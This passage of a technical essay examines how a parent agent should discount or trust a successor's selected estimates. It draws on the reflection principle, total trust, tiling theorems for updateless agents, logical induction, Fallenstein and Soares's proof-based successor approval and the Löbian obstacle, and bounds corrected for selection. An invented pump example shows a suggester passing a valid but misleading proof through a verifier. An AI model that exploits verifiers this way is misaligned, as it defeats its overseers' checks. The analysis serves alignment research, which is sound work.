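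Selective evidence causes a different problem. Suppose the successor studies each option three times and keeps only the most favourable study. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85. Anyone who treats the remaining study as the only one will halve its result and still overvalue the option by 0.42 on average, even for an option named in advance. Picking the best of ten options would increase the overvaluation.

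A parent that knows about the rule can allow for it. The evidence is then "the best of three studies came out at 2", which supports a lower value than "the only study came out at 2". So the parent needs to know how the successor chose what to send.

The parent has no reason to discount the successor's estimate just because the successor reports only one of its ten figures, since that one already takes account of everything the successor learned. The same is true if the successor keeps studying an option until its figure looks good and then stops, because the proof applies to whatever evidence the successor had when it stopped. The final figure must still take account of every result so far, including the discouraging ones.

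### The reflection principle

Philosophers have studied a close relative of this problem, in which the better-informed agent is the reasoner's own future self. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational person should treat her future self as an expert. If Cr₀ is her present degree of belief and Cr₁ her later one, his reflection principle is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Supposing that she will later believe A to degree r, a person should believe A to degree r now. Likewise, supposing that a perfect successor will assign an expected value of v, the parent assigns v now.

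The principle implies that a present belief equals the average of the possible future ones. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) give the example of someone whose belief in a claim will move to 0.6 if she learns F and to 0.2 if she learns that F is false. If she thinks F has a probability of 0.5, her belief in the claim should now be 0.4. They also describe an agent who will notice if a fair coin lands heads but will fail to update if it lands tails. Half the time she will become certain of heads, and half the time she will stay at 0.5, so her future belief in heads averages 0.75, even though it is 0.5 today. The estimates of a successor that registers good news but misses bad news would be inflated in the same way, even if it had only one option to assess. A parent that knew about this fault could still learn a lot from the successor. If it heard that the successor's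 belief in heads was still 0.5, it could conclude that the coin had landed tails.

Many philosophers have offered counterexamples to the Reflection principle, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts them into six types. In David Christensen's example, you are about to take a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% sure of it already. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget the meal and think there is only a 10% chance you had spaghetti. You should not lower your confidence to 10% while looking at the plate.

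Briggs answers with a qualified principle, that you should obey Reflection if you are certain that your future self will update by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, and that everything it takes as evidence will be true. With a few idealizing assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of your own present beliefs, this principle follows from the probability axioms. Its conditions overlap with much of the parent's premises. The drug and forgotten-meal cases both fail to meet them.

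Few agents can be certain of their future rationality, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is how much you expect the future belief to exceed what its evidence supports, given that it turns out to be r. In Patrick Maher's example, Persi is a magician so persuasive that you will believe whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result and is not just guessing. If he says heads, you will be certain of heads, but he will be right only 95% of the time. The correction is therefore 0.05, and your confidence in heads, supposing he says heads, should now be 0.95. For LSQ, the correction can cancel the future belief's effect and leave your confidence where it is today.

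The formula is true by definition, as Briggs recognizes. Like Bayes's theorem, it is useful because it breaks a hard quantity into easier parts. The parent's corresponding correction is the expected overstatement given the report. If the successor's prior variance is 4, this is 0.375 times the report, or 0.65 for a report of 1.74.

The correction can also be zero because errors cancel. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but can still obey Reflection because he expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. But even if a parent knows that its successor's errors balance in this way for each option, it can't conclude that they balance for the option with the highest estimate.

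Van Fraassen's Dutch book argument for Reflection bears on whether a parent is irrational to discount its successor's figures. In the argument, a bookmaker offers a person who violates the principle a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Briggs accepts that such bets exist but denies that they always reveal incoherence. If a person suspects that her future beliefs will be faulty, the bets reveal only self-doubt, which may be well founded.

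### Letting another agent's probabilities decide

Reflection is about whether to adopt another agent's estimates. A parent may only need to know whether to let the other agent choose, which is the question Dorst and colleagues address.

The model has a finite set of possible worlds. The parent's probabilities over these worlds are fixed, while the successor's may depend on which world is actual. An option assigns each world a utility on the parent's scale, and a menu is any finite set of options. The parent *values* the successor if, for every menu, the parent expects to do at least as well by letting the successor pick the option with the highest expected utility under the successor's probabilities as by choosing any single option itself.

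They also define a condition on estimates. The parent *totally trusts* the successor if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the successor's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

where the outer expectation is the parent's and the condition has a positive probability. Their theorem is that the parent values the successor if and only if it totally trusts it.

One half is easier to prove than the other. If total trust fails for some X and t, the parent expects X to be worth less than t when the successor estimates it at t or more. When the successor chooses between X and a sure amount slightly below t, it will take X in exactly the cases where the parent expects X to be worth less than the sure amount. The parent would therefore do better to make the choice itself and take the sure amount.

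The theorem has a consequence for the optimizer's curse. If the successor's menu includes a sure option worth t, such as the fallback, the successor will take that option whenever its highest estimate for the others is below t. A parent that values the successor expects at least t from handing over this menu. It gets exactly t when the successor takes the sure option, so it must expect at least t on average in the remaining cases. So if the successor reports that its selected option is worth at least t, a parent that totally trusts it should agree, however many options there were.

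Total trust is a demanding condition because the successor must maximize the parent's utility function without computational errors, and the parent must be willing to let it choose from any menu that could be constructed from the quantities in question. The successor with a prior variance of 4 does not meet this condition. The parent can let it choose among the ten options, because it ranks them in the same order as the parent would. But if the menu also contains the fallback worth 1.5, the successor will pass over the fallback about 62% of the time, and the parent should expect to lose about 0.10 by letting it choose.

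That successor's figures are also more accurate than the parent's own, with an average squared error of 0.68, compared with 1 for the parent's prior estimate of 0 for each option. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust is equivalent to expecting the other agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy, and that squared error alone isn't enough. A parent can therefore be right to keep the final decision for itself even when its successor is better informed and more accurate on average.

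### Trusting the choice without believing the number

Dorst and colleagues developed their theory for "modest" experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Reflection fails for such experts even when they are excellent. In one of their examples, the parent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible worlds, a and b. The expert assigns 0.9 to a if a is actual, and 0.8 to b if b is actual. The expert is closer to the truth than the parent in both worlds, so the parent should let it decide everything.

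The parent still shouldn't copy the expert's numbers. If it learns that the expert's probability for a is 0.9, it can infer that a is actual and set its own probability to 1. Suppose the expert chooses between a bet that pays 1 if a is actual and a bet that pays 1 if b is. It will always pick the winning bet and value it at 0.9 or 0.8. Its estimate for the chosen bet averages 0.85, but that bet always pays 1, so the estimate is too *low* here.

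If the successor is certain of its own probabilities, valuing it on every possible menu is equivalent to obeying Reflection, so the parent can take all of the successor's estimates at face value. This equivalence no longer holds when the parent defers only on some subjects, as people usually do when they trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

Dorst and colleagues give a case in which the expert is certain of its own probabilities and judges whether a claim is true. There are four equally likely worlds. In one, the claim is true and the expert is certain of it. In another, the claim is false and the expert is certain of that. In the other two, the expert gives the claim a probability of 0.6, but it is true in only one of them. So when the expert's probability is 0.6, the right probability is 0.5. The parent should still prefer the expert's decisions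 to its own for any set of options whose outcomes depend only on whether this claim is true.

Suppose a bet costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the claim is true. The parent would lose 0.05 on average by always buying and break even by never buying. If the expert decides, it buys whenever its figure is 1 or 0.6, and the parent gains about 0.09 on average. But a parent that can see the figure before paying would do better to buy only when it is 1, gaining about 0.11 on average.

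Whether the parent needs to discount the successor's estimate depends on when it has to decide. If it must commit before the successor reaches a conclusion, it can hand over the decision without correcting the slightly inflated 0.6. Correcting the figure to 0.5 helps if the parent can hear the report and then fall back on its own choice.

### Is there a true value to be wrong about?

A Bayesian might take Tani's point about subjectivity further and deny that there is any "true" expected utility for a report to match. On this view, if the successor has drawn the right conclusions from its evidence and its prior, its figure of 1.74 is its expected utility, and it makes no sense to call that figure an overestimate.

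The objection has some force against the usual talk of "true" expected values, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* traces to work on reconciling probability judgments by Lindley, Tversky and Brown in 1979 and by Lindley in 1986. The objection is also right about a single ideal agent. An agent that has conditioned perfectly on everything it knows can't expect its own highest estimate to be too high, because it would already have lowered the estimate to account for that.

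But the parent is a second agent with its own probabilities, and it can use them to assess the successor's report without referring to true values. It can calculate the utility it expects to receive, given that the successor has reported 1.74 for this option. If the result is 1.09, the report is 0.65 too high by the parent's standards. The proof from iterated expectations still holds when the true value is replaced by the utility that actually results, so it doesn't depend on the disputed term.

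The successor could say the same about the parent. By its own probabilities, 1.74 is right and the parent's 1.09 is too low by 0.65. No calculation will settle which prior is better, and the parent has to act on the one it has, but it can ask where the successor's prior came from. If the successor assumes a variance of 4 because it has seen many similar sets of options with widely spread values, then part of the disagreement is a difference in evidence, and the parent should revise its own variance upward. If a designer chose 4 as a convenient default, the parent has learned nothing about the options and should keep its estimate of 1.09.

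## What tiling theorems assume about a successor's maximization

A parent that distrusts its successor's future choices may be able to reject them, or to rewrite the successor in advance to take an action the parent has picked. A tiling theorem gives conditions under which an agent of some design does not prefer to change its own later decisions in this way. The name comes from comparing an agent that keeps its properties from one decision to the next with a tile that repeats across a plane.

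*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Here, the earlier agent-moment is the parent and the later one is the successor, although both may be the same agent at different times.

Older tiling results were about agents that must prove their actions are acceptable, and this requirement led to an obstacle from Löb's theorem. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility, because Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They call their results mathematical sketches.

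### The agent and the five assumptions

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. It calculates expected utilities from its prior, without updating on what it observes.

One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. It is easy to show that this version has no reason to modify itself, but the result is not very interesting because the agent has no second decision to trust. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to one observation at a time and may not know how it will respond to others, which fits the Vingean principle much better. According to the paper's Theorem 3, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given five assumptions.

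The formalism has no explicit time, but it is easier to follow if we imagine one decision happening now and the other later. Suppose the agent can take a self-modifying action m, which forces it to take action f later.

*Limited Self-Modification* requires m to change only one later response, and f cannot be a self-modification itself.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* is the assumption that a self-modification m is worth exactly as much as another action, m′, would be if the agent were going to take f later anyway. The action m′ looks the same as m from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If m is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, m′ is the robot pretending to do so. The assumption rules out environments that reward or punish agents for how they think.

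*Action Coordination* requires the agent to be certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair of actions. This excludes cases like one where an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that thinks it will probably press red the other time presses red, and ends up with $5.

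*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* requires the agent to be certain that it will choose its later actions by UDT 1.0's rule, but it need not know which actions those will be.

The last assumption, *Faith in Joint Argmax*, is the one that matters for the optimizer's curse. The argmax of a set of options is the option with the highest value. Suppose the agent calculates the expected utility of every pair of actions, one now and one later, and finds the best pair. It then chooses its best action now, describing the later action only as "whatever belongs to the best pair". The assumption is that this choice has an expected utility at least as high as the one calculated for the best pair.

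### The chain of inequalities

E[u | x, y] is the agent's expected utility if it does x now and y later, where x is not self-modifying. The proof starts from the value of the self-modifying action and works down the following table, in which each value is at least as high as the one above it.

| Quantity | Relation to the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E[u \| m] | | the self-modifying action |
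| E[u \| m′, f] | equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| highest E[u \| x, f] over all x | at least as high | m′ is one of the possible x |
| highest E[u \| x, y] over all x and y | at least as high | f is one of the possible y |
| highest E[u \| x, "the later part of the best pair"] over all x | at least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| highest E[u \| x, "the later action that looks best alone"] over all x | equal | Action Coordination |
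| highest E[u \| x] over all x | equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The last line is the value of the best ordinary action, with the later choice left open. It is at least as high as the first line, so the agent has no reason to prefer m.

Up to the fourth line of the proof, the later action is a particular one that the agent can name. From the fifth line on, the agent knows it only as the result of a calculation. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the proof make this change without losing any expected utility.

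Demski and colleagues also proved a simpler theorem, which assumes outright that the agent never expects to do better by switching to another policy. They reject this assumption as "bold and unjustifiable". Theorem 3 improves on it because the agent at least reasons about its own decision procedure. Theorem 3 still leaves open whether UDT agents would want to stay UDT agents in general, since real situations can violate its assumptions. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* thinks they probably would not.

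### Knowing how good an unknown move will be

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a weakness of their own proof. The assumption requires an agent to value the unnamed choice at no less than the actual maximum, so the agent must either know the maximum or overestimate it. Knowing that a maximization returns the highest-valued option isn't enough, because an agent can know this without knowing what that value is. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

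To put an exact value on Deep Blue's next move, its programmers would have had to do most of the search they built the machine to do.

A logically omniscient agent meets the assumption easily. It already knows which option has the highest expected utility, say option 4, so "whatever I pick" and "option 4" mean the same thing to it and get the same value. An agent with limited computing power may value option 4 by modelling it in detail but value "whatever I pick" from its record with similar choices, so the two values may not agree.

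### What noise does to the assumption

The optimizer's curse is a reason to expect them to disagree. This is an inference from the theorem, and Demski and colleagues do not claim it.

The ten-option example has only one choice, so it is easier to use the version of the assumption in the paper's appendix, called Faith in Argmax. With only one choice to make, it comes to

E[u | "whatever maximizes"] ≥ highest E[u | y] over all y

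If the agent's figures for the ten options are the raw, noisy estimates from the example, the right-hand side averages 2.18. An agent that knows how noisy its calculations are will value "whatever I pick" at half its highest figure, or 1.09 on average. The assumption therefore fails by 1.09 on average.

An agent unaware of the optimizer's curse does better on this test. It also values its unnamed pick at 2.18, so it meets the assumption by overestimating both sides equally. Demski and colleagues allow for this when they say that the agent may overestimate the maximum. An agent that halves each of its ten estimates also meets the assumption, since both sides then average 1.09. An agent fails if it has learned to discount its choices as a group but not the individual estimates behind them.

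This agent can choose a bad self-modification. Suppose it can force its later self to take option 4, which currently has the highest estimate, at 2.18. If it leaves the choice open, its later self will have time to calculate all ten true values exactly and will pick an option worth 1.54 on average. The agent knows this, compares 2.18 with 1.54, and forces option 4, expecting to gain 0.64. But option 4 is worth only 1.09 on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.45.

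The agent made this mistake even though its beliefs about its later self were correct. It erred because it compared an inflated estimate for a specific action with an accurate estimate for whatever its later self would choose. Any parent that can either commit to an action now or leave the choice to a successor faces the same comparison, and noise in its own estimates will push it toward committing.

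### When the successor knows more than the parent

The assumption looks much safer if the maximizer is a successor with more information. Demski and colleagues' version uses the same probabilities on both sides of the inequality. The successor could instead pick the option by its own estimates, while the parent judges the result by the parent's prior.

In the ten-option example, the left-hand side is then 1.09 and the right-hand side is 0, so the inequality holds and the parent has no reason to force any particular option.

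This is true even if the successor's reported figure is inflated, as long as the successor ranks the options in the same order as the parent would.

More information does not help if the successor ranks its options badly. In the example with the boxes of gold coins, suppose the parent knows that the reliable box holds 50 coins and expects 45 in each of the nine noisy boxes. A successor that picks the box with the highest label will choose a noisy box about 94% of the time. The parent should expect only about 45.3 coins from the successor's choice, and would be right to force it to take the reliable box.

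### What logical induction offers

An agent would meet the original assumption if its estimates for named options were as well calibrated as its estimates for unnamed ones. Logical induction is the best-developed theory of how an agent with limited computing power could learn such calibration, and Demski and colleagues use it as the starting point for a more realistic theorem.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. For example, it can give a probability to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7 long before it could calculate that digit. The probabilities serve as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with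 an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

Many other properties follow from this condition, including a form of unbiasedness. Suppose the inductor prices one statement each day, and the day's error is the price minus the statement's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Each day also has a weight between 0 and 1. If the statements can be settled quickly enough that the earlier outcomes are available to the inductor before it prices the next one, the weighted average of the errors approaches zero. Without such feedback, the average may keep fluctuating, but it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

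The result is relevant to selection because the weights may depend on the inductor's own prices. Suppose the inductor prices ten statements every day and somebody picks the one with the highest price. We can give each statement a weight near 1 when its price is clearly the highest and 0 when it clearly isn't. With good feedback, the average error of the selected prices should then approach zero. Garrabrant and colleagues do not apply their theorem to the optimizer's curse, but it should apply. If the highest of the ten prices were too high on average, a trader could profit by selling that statement every day, and the inductor would learn to lower its highest prices.

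Like the halved figures in the running example, the prices are unbiased in the sense that their errors average zero across cases with the same price, but not across cases with the same true value.

Another group of theorems is about self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor's present expectation of a quantity equals what it expects its later expectation to be. This remains approximately true if both are multiplied by a weight that depends on its later prices. One consequence is approximately

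E_now[φ | P_later(φ) > p] ≥ p

for a statement φ and a probability p. If the inductor currently doubts φ but supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of it, it will now give φ a probability of at least about 95%. The condition has a similar form to the total trust of Dorst and colleagues, with the inductor's later self as the expert.

The exact theorem uses a gradual cutoff at p instead of a sharp one because some statements refer to the inductor's own beliefs. One example is "my later probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that the statement is false, however much it trusts its later self in general.

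These theorems extend to a later choice by maximization, at least when the choice does not affect the quantities themselves. Suppose there are ten quantities, with weights that select whichever one will have the highest expectation later and are split between options that are nearly tied. Applying the theorem to each quantity and adding the results shows that the inductor's present expectation of the value of its later pick approximately equals its present expectation of the highest later estimate, so its expectations include no disappointment.

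Like a parent with a better-informed successor, the inductor should expect the highest later estimate to be at least as high as today's best one. So it values "whatever I pick later" at least as highly as today's best named option, apart from a small error. This is a form of Faith in Argmax for an agent that will have thought for longer. It is derived here from the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, who do not state it themselves.

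### Why this doesn't complete the tiling theorem

All of these guarantees are asymptotic. The errors eventually become small, but the theorems give no useful limit on how long this takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. A parent may learn to correct its highest estimates over thousands of similar decisions, but the theorems don't guarantee that its estimate for one large decision on day 1,000 will be accurate.

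Even a reasoner with the right probabilities can look badly biased for a long time if its errors are correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of long runs of statements that are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that the reasoner can't predict. The reasoner should give each statement 50%, but if a run of a billion statements turns out to be true, its estimates over that run will be too low by an average of 50 percentage points.

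A more basic difficulty is that actions affect utility. Faith in Argmax compares expected utilities *given* that the agent takes each action, but the agent will never take most of them, so it gets no feedback on what would have happened if it had. The argument about ten quantities avoids this problem because their values don't depend on which one the agent picks.

UDT worsens the problem because it relies on the agent's prior. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has not yet done any computation, and its good properties appear only later. An agent that judged its actions by those early beliefs would be using its worst estimates. Demski and colleagues report that earlier work by Martín Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT for this setting, but that it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's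 beliefs would be enough for such a theorem.

### The "Probabilistic Tiling" proof

The earlier forum post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* needs an even stronger version of the assumption. Its agent chooses an action and a successor program at every step. The post argues that if the first program maximizes expected utility, every later one will too.

The proof first assumes that the expected utility of "I take an action" is *equal* to that of the action the agent takes. In the ten-option example, an agent with raw estimates would again be off by 1.09. The post's author thinks a logical inductor probably meets this assumption in the limit. If the two prices differed, traders could buy the cheaper share, sell the more expensive one, and profit once the action made them equivalent.

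The two values can differ even without noise. The post describes an agent playing matching pennies against a powerful predictor that always wins. If the agent follows causal decision theory, it evaluates the choice it didn't make while holding the predictor's guess fixed. It comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each, but it values "I take an action" at 0 because it knows that it always loses. It therefore overvalues its best named option by 0.5, and more accurate calculation wouldn't fix this. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the predictor's guess values all three at 0.

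The other assumptions are that the environment is fair, that the agent can copy the next action of any program it might otherwise hand control to, and that it trusts its later expectations even when it supposes that it will take a particular action. A commenter questioned the last assumption. The author replied that it requires the action to be known by the time of the later estimate, then became less confident in the assumption.

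The proof also fails if the agent explores, meaning that it sometimes tries actions it doesn't think are best, because the later choice is then no longer a maximum. But without exploration, its estimates for actions it never takes can become nonsense. The proof also relies on exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit, and it doesn't deal with noise that could weaken a long chain of successors.

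### If the assumption is only slightly wrong

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an unrefereed 2026 note on what happens to Theorem 3 when its key assumption holds only approximately. It is on the personal website of a mathematics PhD student, who gives only a first name, Ed, in *Welcome to my digital garden!*.

The note's first theorem is that if Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε for every relevant pair of decisions, no self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. This can be checked from the table above. The proof uses the assumption only once, and every later step is an exact equality, so the error doesn't grow. A small amount of noise can therefore make self-modification look only slightly better. With the raw estimates of the ten-option example, however, the gap averages 1.09, as much as the selected option is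 worth.

The note also argues, using a theory of bounded rational inductive agents, that the gap vanishes on average as the agent learns. That part is less secure, because its second theorem shows only that the agent's regret averages out to zero. Regret is the difference in true value between the best pair of actions and the pair the agent chose, and it does not measure the optimizer's curse. With ten equally good options, the agent has no regret whichever one it picks, yet its highest estimate is still too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the error.

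Closing that gap also requires the agent's estimates to converge on the true values, which the note ensures by separately assuming that they track the rewards the agent receives. Its most general result also requires the agent to commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often. The note acknowledges that an agent with only one decision to make can't do that.

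## Which reported bounds survive selection

A proven bound still holds after a wide search, but a confidence bound can fail far more often than its stated error rate. The parent can correct for this, but the correction usually lowers the bound, so the parent will reject some good proposals.

### Approving a successor by proof

Fallenstein and Soares use a proven bound to let a parent approve its own replacement. The parent is a suggester-verifier agent, so it needs a proof that an action is at least as good as its fallback. It has observed o and is considering an action a that installs a successor of the same design. The parent checks proofs in a theory T, and the successor will have its own suggester, fallback policy and theory T′ for checking proofs.

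The proof first splits the expected utility of a according to what the successor will observe:

EU(o, a) = P(∗) × EU(∗) + Σ P(o′) × EU′(o′, successor(o′))

The sum runs over every observation o′ the successor might make. P(o′) is the probability of that observation, successor(o′) is the action the successor then takes, and EU′ gives that action's expected utility. The ∗ term covers the chance that the successor never gets to observe and act as designed. In Soares's version, this happens when the installation fails, perhaps because of a cosmic ray.

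The parent also needs a better-fallback condition. If the successor did nothing except follow its own fallback policy, the result would have to be at least as good as the parent's fallback:

P(∗) × EU(∗) + Σ P(o′) × EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

Suppose the installation fails with probability 0.1, and failure is worth 0.2. Otherwise the successor makes one of two observations. The first has probability 0.5 and leaves the successor a fallback worth 0.6, and the second has probability 0.4 and leaves it a fallback worth 0.5. The left side is then 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.52, so the condition holds if the parent's fallback is worth 0.5.

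The parent still has to show that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback. By inspecting the successor's code, it can prove that for every o′ the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action a′ for which T′ proves

EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′))

If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides are equal. Otherwise the parent has to get from "T′ proves this inequality" to "this inequality is true". It does so with a soundness schema, which is a list of axioms, one for each property φ of the natural numbers:

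for all n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

Observations and actions come from finite sets, so the parent can number them and apply the schema to the inequality. The successor's action is therefore at least as good as its fallback action after every observation. Replacing the fallback actions in the sum with the successor's actual actions can't lower the total, which was already at least EU(o, fallback(o)), so EU(o, a) is at least that high too. In the numerical example, the parent knows that the successor is worth at least 0.52 without knowing any of the actions it will take.

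### The Löbian obstacle

This argument fails if the successor uses the same theory as the parent. If T and T′ are the same, the schema implies that T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for all n, then T proves φ(n) for all n. For the inequality above, this means T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which makes that fallback the worst of all policies. If both agents use ordinary set theory, the schema isn't available, so a parent can fail to approve an obviously safe successor. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

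The simplest way around it is a descending series of theories, each with axioms stating that the one below is sound. A parent that starts at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, but after seven rewrites no lower level remains. Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite series that Fallenstein found, in which each theory proves the next one sound for a restricted class of statements. An agent using this series can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

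A parent that trusts its successors too freely has a different problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. So it waits, every later version does the same, and no one ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

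### Why the search does no harm to a proof

If the theory is sound, a million attempts to prove false inequalities will yield no proofs. A statistical test that wrongly passes 5% of bad candidates would pass about 50,000 of a million such candidates.

The two agents also use the same definition of expected utility. The function EU′ in the parent's sum also appears in the successor's theorems. The successor doesn't substitute a noisy estimate of its own, so its search has no estimation error to select for.

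The theory does have to be sound without exception. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a suggester that found the inconsistency could get any policy past the verifier, as Fallenstein and Soares note in discussing Gödel machines. A bug in the proof checker could have a similar effect. A wide search for proofs is more likely to find any such flaw than a narrow one.

### Proofs about estimated quantities

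Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical world. The world model inside EU will usually contain measured numbers, and a proof establishes what the model implies given those numbers, including any errors in them.

They don't discuss selection among measured quantities, so this example is invented. A parent needs a pump, and the utility of a design is the probability that it works. Its fallback is a pump known to work with probability 0.93. A workshop tested twenty new designs 100 times each and wrote the observed success rates into the definition of EU. In fact, all twenty work with probability 0.90.

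The suggester looks for a design with at least 94 successes. A design chosen in advance has about a 12% chance of reaching 94, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is about 92%. The suggester then submits a short proof that 0.94 ≥ 0.93. The verifier accepts the proof because it is valid, though it shows only that one number in a table is larger than another. As a result, the parent gives up a success rate of 0.93 for one of 0.90.

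The flaw is in the definition of EU. If EU were defined as the expected success rate given all the test results, under the parent's own prior, the proof would apply to a figure that needs no discount. Alternatively, the model could use a lower bound for each pump instead of the observed rate, and any proof would then be as reliable as the bounds it used.

### Confidence bounds for the winner

In the ten-option example, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so the ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound for an option is its estimate minus 1.645. For an option chosen in advance, this bound exceeds the option's true value only 5% of the time.

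Suppose all n options have the same true value and independent errors. The option with the highest estimate then has the largest error, so its bound fails whenever any of the n bounds fails. For 95% bounds, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for ten options and over 99% for 100. Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues show in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* that intervals reported only for parameters selected after seeing the data lose their stated coverage. They suggest measuring this loss by the false coverage-statement rate, the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value. For a successor that always reports one interval, this rate is the probability that the interval is wrong.

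After selection, the bound fails less often when the options' true values differ. In the running example, the average winning estimate is 2.18, which gives a bound of 0.53. Given that estimate, the option's true value averages 1.09 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the bound fails about 22% of the time. The bound is less reliable when the winning estimate is higher. At an estimate of 3.29, the bound of 1.645 equals the average true value, so it fails half the time.

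Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, examine JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. At 12 of them, the training had small, statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, the treated group earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135.

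Andrews and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse alone can't explain the disappointing replication of San Jose's result, and that the effects at the old and new sites probably differed. In simulations based on the trial, ordinary 95% intervals for the site with the highest estimate covered its true effect only about 80% of the time. But San Jose's estimate was so far above the other sites' that correcting for selection hardly changed it. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors of the site estimates because the original report didn't give them.

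### Bounds that hold for every option at once

The most general fix is to make all the bounds hold simultaneously. If all ten hold, the bound for the selected option holds, whatever rule the successor used to select it.

The Bonferroni method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the options. With ten options, each bound may fail with probability 0.5%, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%. The successor then subtracts 2.58 standard deviations from each estimate instead of 1.645. With 100 options it subtracts 3.29, and with a million about 5.3. The method works even if the errors are correlated. If they are independent, it subtracts only slightly more than necessary, since the exact multiplier for ten options is 2.57.

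A reported estimate of 2.18 now has a lower bound of −0.40, which is below the value of an average option. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) describes simultaneous coverage as conservative when there are very many possible inferences, because it must also cover the many intervals that nobody will report.

This caution makes the parent refuse some good proposals. Suppose its fallback is worth 0.8 and it accepts a proposal only if the simultaneous bound is higher. It then accepts about 8% of proposals, and consulting the successor is worth about 0.09 on average. That average is 0.26 with the uncorrected bound, 0.29 if the parent accepts everything, and 0.34 under the best possible rule. A parent that wants to maximize expected utility therefore shouldn't require a high-confidence bound before accepting. Such a bound suits a parent that especially wants to avoid replacing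 its fallback with something worse.

The same drawback appears in the pump example. With twenty designs, each bound can have at most a 0.25% chance of failing. A design with 94 successes then has a lower bound of about 0.84, so the bad proof no longer works. But a design must now succeed in all 100 tests for its lower bound to exceed 0.93, and even a pump that works 96% of the time has less than a 2% chance of doing that.

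### Bounds that allow for having won

Simultaneous bounds apply the same correction no matter how far the winning option's estimate is ahead of the others. When it is far ahead, selection adds little bias and a large correction is unnecessary. Conditional inference bases the size of the correction on the winner's lead.

Suppose the winner's estimate is 2.18 and the runner-up's is 1.42, which are about the average values in the running example. Given that the winner beat 1.42, its estimate is a draw from a normal distribution with everything below 1.42 cut off. The question is then how low the winner's true value could be. For each possible true value t, we can calculate

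(probability of an estimate above 2.18) ÷ (probability of an estimate above 1.42)

The 95% lower bound is the value of t at which an option worth t would have exactly a 5% chance of an estimate of at least 2.18, given that its estimate passed 1.42. Here t is −1.90. An option worth −1.90 would hardly ever have an estimate above 1.42, but one in twenty of those estimates would also be above 2.18.

The bound depends heavily on the runner-up:

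| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional 95% lower bound for a winner at 2.18 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1.42 | −1.90 |
| 2.08 | −27.8 |

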